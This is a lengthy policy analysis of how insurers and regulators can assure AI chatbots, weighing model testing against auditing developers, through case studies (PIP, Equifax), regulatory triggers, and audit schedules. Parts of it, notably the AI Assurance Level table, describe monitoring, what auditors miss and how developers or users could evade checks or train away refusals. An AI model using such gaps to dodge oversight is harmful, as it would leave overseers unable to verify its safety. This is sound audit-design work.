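Some researchers had hoped to predict software's reliability from how it improves as engineers remove bugs. They would plot how rarely each successive bug caused a failure, then extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. From the fitted line, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

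The reply is right about testing, but it doesn't follow that process evidence fills the gap. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who had made a similar case against relying on tests, were unhappy to see others use it to defend DO-178B. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) paraphrases that defence roughly as saying that regulators demand a very low failure rate, nobody can prove it, so regulators accept something insufficient instead. They argue that good practice is evidence that software might contain no relevant faults at all, not evidence for a particular failure rate. The aircraft standard seems to have been written with similar caution. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that it gave no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of development, since the available methods didn't produce results "in which confidence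 can be placed".

The extreme safety of airliners is a strong point in favor of certifying processes. Strigini (2025) calls the record of scheduled air travel remarkable, though he asks how anyone can show that a system meets a one-in-a-billion requirement. The National Research Council thought that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the careful, risk-averse culture it encourages. But Graydon and Holloway warn that nobody has properly measured the link between compliance and safety, and that careful developers could be the cause of both. Several participants at their 2014 workshop expected the best teams to keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. A standard could still help by keeping bad teams out, or by giving an inspector the power to insist on a safer design.

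The dispute over whether to assure the process or the product is narrower for a chatbot than for a flight control system. An insurer that accepts 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 can test a chatbot to that standard with about 30,000 trials, provided none produces a dangerous answer, so it has no good reason to rely on process alone. For failure rates near one in a billion, as in flight control, neither side has a good method.

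The committee's remedy is also hard to apply to AI. The committee thought developers could collect compelling evidence at a reasonable cost only for small, simple components, and a language model is large and complex. But the chatbot's developer could put a small conventional program after the model to block any answer that gives a dose above the maximum for a listed medicine. An assessor could check the program's logic and table of maximum doses almost completely. The program wouldn't catch a bad answer about drug interactions, but the hardest claim about doses would no longer depend only on the model.

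### PIP and Equifax

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. European rules required it to hire an outside body to assess its quality system and the design of its implants, and it chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants. A UK government review later found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture or leak as other brands. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

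TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, according to the EU's Court of Justice, which considered the case in 2017. In that time, TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits in advance, and it never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Mas told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before inspections. The paperwork described a sound process that PIP did not follow.

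Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. A laboratory could also have opened an implant bought from a clinic. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to check records or test devices, but had to act when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. In 2021, the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires surprise inspections at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of products. Similarly, a chatbot auditor could test the live app with questions about medicines, using ordinary accounts and without telling the developer when.

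The credit-reporting company Equifax failed in a different way. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, widely used web software, announced a critical flaw and released a fix. Equifax's policy was to install critical fixes within 48 hours, and its security team emailed an alert to several hundred staff. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the developer who knew where Equifax used Struts wasn't on the mailing list, and that his manager hadn't forwarded the alert. Attackers got in through a customer website in May. Equifax didn't notice until the end of July, and the breach exposed the personal data of about 147 million people.

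Equifax also had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its information security, issued by a unit of the accounting firm EY, according to a December 2017 MarketWatch report. Such a certificate covers only the operations named in its scope, so it doesn't prove that EY's staff examined the website that failed. AI buyers will find similar security certificates on trust centers, the websites where frontier developers usually list them, as Gomez and colleagues describe.

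Process auditing partly worked at Equifax, though, because it identified the right problem two years before the breach. In 2015, the company's own auditors examined how it installed repairs and found more than 8,500 known weaknesses with overdue repairs. The company didn't fix the problem properly and never ran a follow-up audit. If the insurer reads only one old audit report, it should therefore pick one with bad findings and ask for proof of what the developer did about them.

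### Whether certified companies do better

People remember PIP and Equifax because they failed, and courts have no reason to write judgments about certified companies whose products work. To find out whether certification is associated with better results, researchers have to compare many companies.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies certified to the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and among survivors, their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The business results are hard to interpret as evidence of quality, since some customers buy only from certified suppliers. A company may also seek a certificate because it already plans to expand.

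Results for safety standards are more encouraging. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work. They concluded that workplaces that adopted the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses, and that certification then reduced cases by about 20%. However, employers report these injuries themselves, and researchers can't fully rule out that the certified workplaces would have improved without certification.

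Certified companies may be safer because certification improved them or because safer companies seek it, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that ordinary workplaces have 10 injuries a year and those about to seek certification have 8. (These starting figures are invented.) A 20% cut brings the second group down to 6.4, so a customer who picks a certified workplace gets one with 36% fewer injuries than an ordinary one. But a government that required every workplace to get certified could expect a cut of at most 20%, and probably less, because reluctant companies might do only what the certificate required. Similarly, an insurer can learn something about chatbot developers from which ones choose to get certified, but it will learn less once a law requires them all to.

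Neither study measured whether customers were safer with a certified company's products. Together, the studies support a modest preference for certified companies, but they don't give the insurer a reason to skip the medicines test.

### Warning signs in the records

PIP's auditors saw reassuring documents, so an assessor should be suspicious of records that look too good. Suppose the head of safety approves 250 releases a year by hand and has a 1% chance of being late with each one. The chance of a year with no late approvals is about 8%. A perfect record is possible, but the assessor should find out how the company achieved it.

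A record with no failed tests is even stranger. Suppose the chatbot must complete 30,000 trials each week without a single failure. Even if it were ten times safer than the insurer requires, it would fail the test in about 13 weeks of the year, and its chance of passing all 52 would be roughly 1 in 6 million. If it passes every week, either it is much safer than that, somebody is rerunning the test, or the grader is missing failures.

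| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff never record an exception | Software enforces the rule | Compare the server logs with the approvals |
| The developer has never stopped a release | Engineers drop bad versions before the formal test | Ask for abandoned versions and every test run |
| Many results fall just inside the limit | The chatbot's usual failure rate is close to the limit | Have other pharmacists regrade a sample |
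| Staff wrote the records after the event | They moved old records to a new system | Compare creation times with emails and logs from the day |
| The auditor depends on the client's fees | Few auditors have the skills | Ask what share of its income comes from the client, and who can dismiss it |

Dependence on fees is the hardest of these problems to fix, because most certifiers are paid by the companies they certify. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland. EY audited Equifax's accounts as well as certifying its security. The National Research Council found that Common Criteria evaluators often came from another department of the company that the vendor had hired to prepare its evidence. Moving the auditor in-house doesn't remove the problem. Gomez and colleagues cite a concern that internal auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

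How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random group among 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had others repeat some of the measurements, and later paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

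The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't tell which mattered most. But the insurer can copy most of the changes cheaply. It can choose the auditor itself, pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and hire a second team to recheck a few releases without telling the first team in advance which ones.

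## When the developer is a more workable target than the model

An insurer with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it between testing a chatbot and auditing the company that makes it. Legislators face a similar choice between regulating AI models and regulating the companies that train them. Most of the published argument concerns laws, but much of it also applies to contracts.

### How long findings last and what they cost

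Gomez and colleagues rate audits at the model, system and governance levels by how quickly the findings become unreliable, how much the audit costs and how much it interferes with releases. They also rate an audit that combines all three levels.

| Level | Decay of findings | Cost | Friction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High | New jailbreaks and new models overtake the findings; specialists are scarce; the audit can hold up a release |
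| System | Medium | Medium | Medium | Logging and access controls change more slowly; ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills; the work rarely blocks a release |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low | Lines of authority seldom change; interviews and documents supply most of the evidence |
| All three | Low | High | Medium | One level can reveal a failure at another; the team needs several kinds of expert; it can schedule its work around releases |

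The ratings are reasoned judgements based on auditing standards and earlier research, not measurements of how long findings lasted or what audits cost. Their order is plausible for the chatbot that is updated weekly, because a test of one version is out of date within a week, while the head of safety's power to refuse a release should last much longer.

Even so, "low" may understate how quickly governance findings go out of date at a fast-growing company. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic had doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can depart from established procedures long before the next yearly audit. A new model often comes with a new name or date, but the insurer gets no such signal that last year's governance finding has expired if the head of product quietly gains the power to overrule the head of safety.

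One more model test may also cost less than the rating suggests, because many frontier developers already include outside evaluators in their release process. The combined audit's findings go out of date slowly only in the sense that a failure at one level may show up at another, and the model test within it goes out of date as fast as it would alone.

Gomez and colleagues warn that governance-level findings may not match the actual state of a company's systems. Their example is Equifax, which had written policies but left known weaknesses unrepaired. Similarly, the chatbot's head of safety could read a test report and sign the release every week even though a fault had kept the medicines filter switched off in the live app since March. A governance auditor could find all 26 signatures in order. A system-level auditor would have a good chance of discovering that the filter was off, but somebody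 would have to test the live chatbot to learn how many dangerous answers were getting through.

### The argument for regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the risks of the most advanced AI should focus on large developers more than on particular models or uses. Their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. Dean Ball later became a White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

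One argument for assuring the developer rather than the model is that models change quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time to do so. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at maths and coding, yet was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. A company can therefore make a model more capable without using much more computing power to train it.

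Measuring that computing power also requires decisions that legislators may not foresee, such as whether to count the power a company uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Some models, such as Cursor's, keep learning from their users, which raises the question of whether running them counts as training. Two states could decide these questions differently, so that the same model falls under one state's law but not the other's.

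Legislators could instead make the law apply when a model has a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing. A company that never checked whether its model could help design a pathogen would have no result that brought it under the law.

Some risks also don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop dangerous releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology, and the other is much weaker but has been trained on it. An assessor might reasonably pass each model on its own and miss the danger of letting the first consult the second. To find that danger, the assessor has to know which models the company has and who can connect them.

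AI developers have been compared to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so US regulators supervise the bank itself. A drug maker usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the rules apply first to the drug. A chatbot that is updated weekly is more like the bank's product, since its developer can change it with each update or switch off a filter on any day.

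The comparison with banks works well for models that run on the developer's own servers. It doesn't show that supervision would work, since supervised banks also fail. The contrast with drugs is less sharp than it sounds, because regulators also inspect drug factories. A downloaded model is more like a drug than a bank in at least one respect, because the developer can no longer change people's copies.

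Under a law about models, somebody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would make this problem easier. They suggest that a large developer should report at regular intervals whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether or not it called the result a new model. Somebody would still have to judge what was "major", but a developer could no longer avoid reporting a dangerous ability by calling the model an update.

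### Whom a law covers, what it requires and what assessors check

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish the trigger that brings a company under a law from the duties that follow. In assurance, what evidence an assessor examines is a separate question. A law could cover companies based on their size, require them to test whether each of their models gives help with weapons, and have inspectors repeat some of those tests. So someone can agree that the law should cover large developers and still insist on testing their models.

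The choice of trigger has large effects. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines the same number of operations with at least $100 million spent on training in the past year.

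Here is how the three triggers would treat four invented companies:

| Company | Over $1 billion on AI research | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An established developer that spends $5 billion on research, earns $10 billion and trains very large models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A start-up with no revenue that spends $600 million, mostly on training one very large model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
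| A rich company that spends $2 billion on research but trains only efficient models below 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A small firm that spends $5 million adapting a downloaded model to attack computer networks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up might have a model as capable as the established developer's, but fewer procedures and less experience. California would still count it as a frontier developer, with lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold partly to spare small companies and partly because regulators have few experts. They accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for those models.

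Companies may also try to stay below a threshold, for example by dividing their research spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few developers. Developers could use similar tricks to stay below limits on computing power. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, compare these limits to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many customers responded to that rule by splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

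Whether a law joins two thresholds with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or one that could be expected to perform as well as such a model from 2024. The final version required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the "or" was meant to cover efficient models and the "and" to exclude models that had become cheap to train. California's current law and ARI's plan both use "and", so they don't cover the rich company in the table.

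### The argument for looking at models

*Legal Considerations*, which is older than Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, defends thresholds based on computing power on practical grounds. A regulator can measure and verify how much computing power a developer used. The developer can estimate the amount before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Testing a model's abilities is usually possible only after training, and risk is harder still to measure.

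Toner and Fist add that, for a given type of model, ability increases with computing power, so new abilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most computing power. They also note that a high threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to examine their accounts.

Neither source treats computing power as enough. It is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk, and both proxies can become less reliable. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to revise the limit repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless.

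A threshold in dollars could go out of date too. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) predicts that more companies may produce leading models if progress stops depending on ever larger pre-training runs. He presents this as a problem for laws based on computing power. But it would also weaken the argument for watching a handful of big spenders, because a company with a better method might need much less money. ARI's solution is for the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

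Caputo also observes that the two approaches can be closer in practice than on paper. The EU's AI Act classifies models, but he thinks its regulators have probably relied on knowing which few companies to watch. When OpenAI makes a new model, for example, the European Commission can decide that the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to it.

These defences concern the triggers that bring a company under the law. Whatever the trigger, there are stronger reasons for an assessor to examine models. A dangerous ability has to be found in a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by letting it attack a simulated network.

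ARI adds that testing a model can reveal that it has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, while examining the company can reveal that it never ran the tests. Its plan calls for one government team to test the models and another to examine each developer's safety practices, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

A customer also has to know about the product it uses. A careful developer may sell one model that is good at medical questions and a cheaper one that isn't, and the insurer can't learn from an audit of the company which one it has bought. A new developer may have no history for an auditor to sample, even if its first model is excellent, and tests of the model are then the only substantial evidence.

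Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the hardest case for a developer-level approach. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't repair or recall it, though it can still quickly repair its own chatbot. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters or train the model further. The small firm in the table could do both while spending far less than any of the thresholds, however well the original developer behaved.

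### Federal checks in 2026

California and Illinois both start with the developer, and Illinois will also require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The federal government focused on models at first. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so all five major US developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

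CAISI evaluates models' abilities related to cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that are still unreleased. The Future Society's count showed that developers announce updates much more often than that, although many updates only add features. Participation is voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law when the agreements were announced.

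In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design another voluntary arrangement. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies.
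3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The trigger is a measured ability, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, but a developer would gain less here by not testing for it, because the government runs its own tests, though the developer would still have to submit the model.

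The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the reviews would be truly voluntary. ARI, an advocacy group, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. That claim is hard to reconcile with the order's text.

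Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the framework, because it was not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big companies had seen it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because no check after release can stop people from getting the weights.

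Checks before release work better for major new models than for weekly updates. If the chatbot's developer gave the government 30 days with every version, officials would have four or five versions to test at any time, and urgent fixes would reach users a month late. The order partly avoids this by covering only models above the cyber threshold, but somebody still has to decide which updates to a covered model need another check.

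In September, the White House turned to developers' own controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement that requires monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore covers a company if it chose to sign, whatever its size.

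According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the Accord promises "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". An outside audit could support that promise only if readers knew what the auditor had checked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both announce clean audits even if those audits differed greatly.

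CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board review of compliance by then.

| Arrangement | What it covers | What the developer does | What outsiders examine |
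|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of very large models, with more duties for those with high revenue | Publishes a report on each new or substantially modified model; large developers also publish a safety framework | What the developer publishes |
| Federal testing agreements | Companies that signed | Provides models, often with weaker safeguards | Individual models |
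| Federal framework under the June order | Models above a classified cyber threshold | May give the government early access | Individual models |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Sets up controls, an internal team and a board committee | The developer's controls |

The insurer would not learn from any of these whether version 31 gives safe advice about medicines. Federal testers look for threats to national security, and an auditor under the Accord may never open the insurer's app.

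### Conditions for choosing the developer

Frequent updates are the clearest reason to start with the developer. Suppose that a full test of the chatbot costs $20,000 and a yearly audit of the developer costs $200,000 (both prices are invented). If the audit lets the insurer skip s full tests a year, it pays for itself when:

s × $20,000 > $200,000, so s > 10

The change plan described earlier reduced the number of full tests from 52 to about nine, saving about $860,000. But the saving is real only if the insurer has good reason to trust the developer's retests and its decisions about which changes are minor, and the audit provides most of that reason. For a chatbot with four versions a year, testing every version would cost only $80,000, so the insurer should do that.

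Auditing the developer is also more workable when a model has many variants. If a developer sells the same model to doctors, insurers and schools with different prompts and tools, each variant needs its own test, but one audit can cover the release procedure for all of them. An auditor must first confirm that the developer uses one procedure for every variant, since exceptions like Anthropic's contractor platforms are easy to miss.

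Internal use is another reason to assess the developer. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and outsiders can't test it without the company's help. Gomez and colleagues note that model-level audits may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. An auditor can still check who has access to these models, whether anyone monitors what the models do, and how well the company protects the weights.

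These conditions make a developer-level approach useful, but it is feasible only if the developer has stable procedures and keeps records that an auditor can inspect. If the developer rewrites its release procedure every few months, the auditor will have sampled procedures that are no longer in use. If it doesn't record which file it tested, or won't show anyone the logs, the auditor has only interviews and policy documents, roughly what TÜV Rheinland had at PIP.

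A chatbot that changes every week and comes from a company with poor records is hard to assure by any method. The insurer could ask for a version that stays fixed for six months and test that. A fixed version would also delay safety improvements for the insurer's members, so the contract should allow urgent repairs, followed by a retest. If the developer refuses, the insurer can limit the chatbot to questions where a wrong answer would do little harm, or choose another supplier.

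### A weekly chatbot, a diagnostic model and an open-weight release

For the weekly chatbot, the insurer should start with the developer if the records are good. The developer updates the chatbot 52 times a year, and its staff decide which updates are minor and run the retests that the insurer relies on. The auditor should concentrate on those decisions and retests, because a mistake there could affect dozens of versions. The insurer still needs its own full tests of the medicines advice at intervals, through its members' app.

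Suppose a hospital buys a model for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays, runs it on its own servers and will keep the same weights for three years. The hospital should assess the model rather than the developer. It can test the model on 2,000 of its past scans, record the model file's hash and check whenever it likes that the file in use still matches. An audit of the developer's release procedure would mostly describe a procedure that the developer had used once for this product. FDA's pilot also suggests that such an audit couldn't replace a review of how well the model diagnoses.

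If the maker went out of business, the hospital's test result would remain useful, but an audit of the maker would quickly lose its value. The hospital would need to test again if it bought a different scanner or began treating many more children. It should also ask how the maker handles complaints and warns customers about faults, since other hospitals may discover a problem first. If the maker switched to monthly updates, auditing the maker would become more useful compared with testing.

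An open-weight release needs different checks before and after the developer publishes the weights. The developer can't reverse the decision to publish, so beforehand an auditor should find out who makes it, on what evidence, and whether that person has ever refused a release. The evidence should include tests of what the model can do after skilled people have tried to train away its refusals. An auditor can learn little from a claim that the model's filters work, because users can remove them.

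Once the file of model weights is public, testing is easier in one way than for any hosted chatbot. The file has a fixed hash, so researchers anywhere can test exactly the same weights without asking permission, and their findings accumulate over the years instead of going out of date with each update. The findings apply only to that file, though, and a hosting company's version may answer differently, as Gao and colleagues found.

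Anyone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company should test the model as that company serves it, and audit the company if it often changes its settings. The original developer may not know that the host exists. If an insurer downloads the weights and retrains them every week on its members' questions, the insurer's own release procedure most needs an audit.

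## Planning the depth and frequency of combined checks

An insurer that wants to check both a chatbot and its developer must decide how often and how deeply to check each. Checking everything every week would cost too much, and checking everything once a year would leave most of the chatbot's 52 versions unexamined.

### How often to check what

Brundage and colleagues sort what an auditor examines by how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture, incident response and security change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year is usually enough. Training runs, releases and serious incidents happen irregularly, and each should trigger a review of whether the controls worked and the decision was sound. The live service can change within hours, so software has to monitor it continuously and raise an alert when it departs from what the auditor approved.

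The possible harm matters as well as the speed. Suppose that members have 100,000 conversations a week and a fault raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That adds 90 dangerous answers a week. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time and the next check always finds it, it will last for half the interval between checks on average:

| Interval between checks | Average life of the fault | Extra dangerous answers |
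|---|---|---|
| One year | 26 weeks | 2,340 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 585 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 45 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | Fewer than 1 |

The last row is too optimistic, because a check quick enough to run every hour won't always find the fault. Even a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations. An hourly comparison with saved answers can show that the chatbot has changed, but somebody still has to find out whether it has become more dangerous.

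More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An hourly comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year. If the software alerts staff only after three failed comparisons in a row, they can expect about one false alert a year, provided that false alarms occur independently. Waiting for the third failure delays each alert by two hours.

For slower checks, Gomez and colleagues compare annual, half-yearly and quarterly audits, one-off reviews and continuous auditing. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take up more of the development and safety teams' time. The researchers cite a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits.

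Buyers can already get quarterly tests for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for agents called AIUC-1, and the assessment firm Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the standard's first authorised auditor. AIUC tests each agent in thousands of adversarial scenarios and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. Testers examine the agent's behaviour again every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA now offer this certificate together with a SOC 2 examination of the company's controls. The package combines a product check with a process check, but quarterly tests of a chatbot updated weekly would cover 4 of its 52 versions a year.

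### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how deep an audit goes. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the developer's unverified claims.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off; an organisation chart and written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
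| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; some access to models' internals; samples of training and test logs; interviews across teams | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
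| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. Several million dollars a year looks low for AAL-4, which calls for surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. The researchers intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking compliance with an AI agreement between the US and China.

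An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests through an API produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release rule for that deployment. So AAL-2 already combines a model test with a process check. AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

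Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that some professions wouldn't accept AAL-1 work as an audit. AAL-1 is labeled "limited assurance", a term accountants also use, so a buyer should ask whether it has the same meaning here.

In January 2026, the researchers thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both only with significant investment soon. METR's reviews give some idea of what had been done by late 2026. Its 11-week study at Anthropic was about the right length for AAL-2 but covered only one question, and its pilot with four companies covered only one kind of risk. Its October review involved no testing, so in that respect it fell short of AAL-1.

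So auditors had carried out parts of AAL-2 roughly on schedule, but it is unclear whether any audit had met the whole definition. AAL-3 still looked some way off. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one route to AAL-3, but it also requires records that account for the company's computing power, and someone other than the company has to pay. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions that his think tank, AVERI, plans audit pilots but doesn't intend to become the auditor itself.

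### A one-year programme for the weekly chatbot

Suppose the chatbot's business customers, including the insurer, put $700,000 into a fund for a year of outside checks and choose the auditor themselves. (The budget and prices are invented.) The developer releases a version every Monday. The week 22 version is the major release, with a newly trained base model, and the other 51 are updates under the change plan described earlier.

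| When | Checks on the model | Checks on the process | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | Hashes and settings; the retest of 300 difficult questions; a comparison of the app's answers with saved ones | Software confirms that the passing result and the approval came before the release | 52 × $1,000 = $52,000 |
| 12 updates chosen at random | The auditor asks 300 secret questions through ordinary members' accounts | The auditor traces the update from new training data to server logs, including changes staff considered immaterial | 12 × $5,000 = $60,000 |
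| Every sixth version since the last full test | The full medicines test of 1,000 conversations | The insurer resets its doubt if the version passes | 8 × $20,000 = $160,000 |
| The major release | The full medicines test; attacks by specialists; tests of web search and other tools | Who approved the release, on what evidence, and whether the old procedures suit the new model | $100,000 |
| Once a year | A review of whether the tests still cover the dangers members face | All release records; interviews; the head of safety's authority; an incident drill | $200,000 |
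| When something goes wrong | Extra tests | Extra investigation | $128,000 in reserve |

Most of the $1,000 for each release pays two pharmacists. If each spends a minute on every answer, they need ten hours in total, which comes to $800 at $80 an hour. The full tests fall in weeks 6, 12, 18, 28, 34, 40, 46 and 52, because the test at the major release restarts the count. At the major release, the insurer can't carry over its old conclusion with 1% of added doubt, since a new base model may behave differently in every respect.

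The 12 random checks would probably reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If staff had botched the retest for 10 of the 52 versions, the checks would have about a 5% chance of missing all 10. If staff had botched three, the chance of missing all three would be about 45%. The annual audit therefore covers every release record, since reading records takes little work compared with repeating tests.

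The auditor should do the annual work between weeks 8 and 14. The developer then has about two months to fix any weaknesses before the major release, and the auditor can check the fixes in week 22. If the audit came in December, the year's most important decision would go through procedures that no outsider had examined for months.

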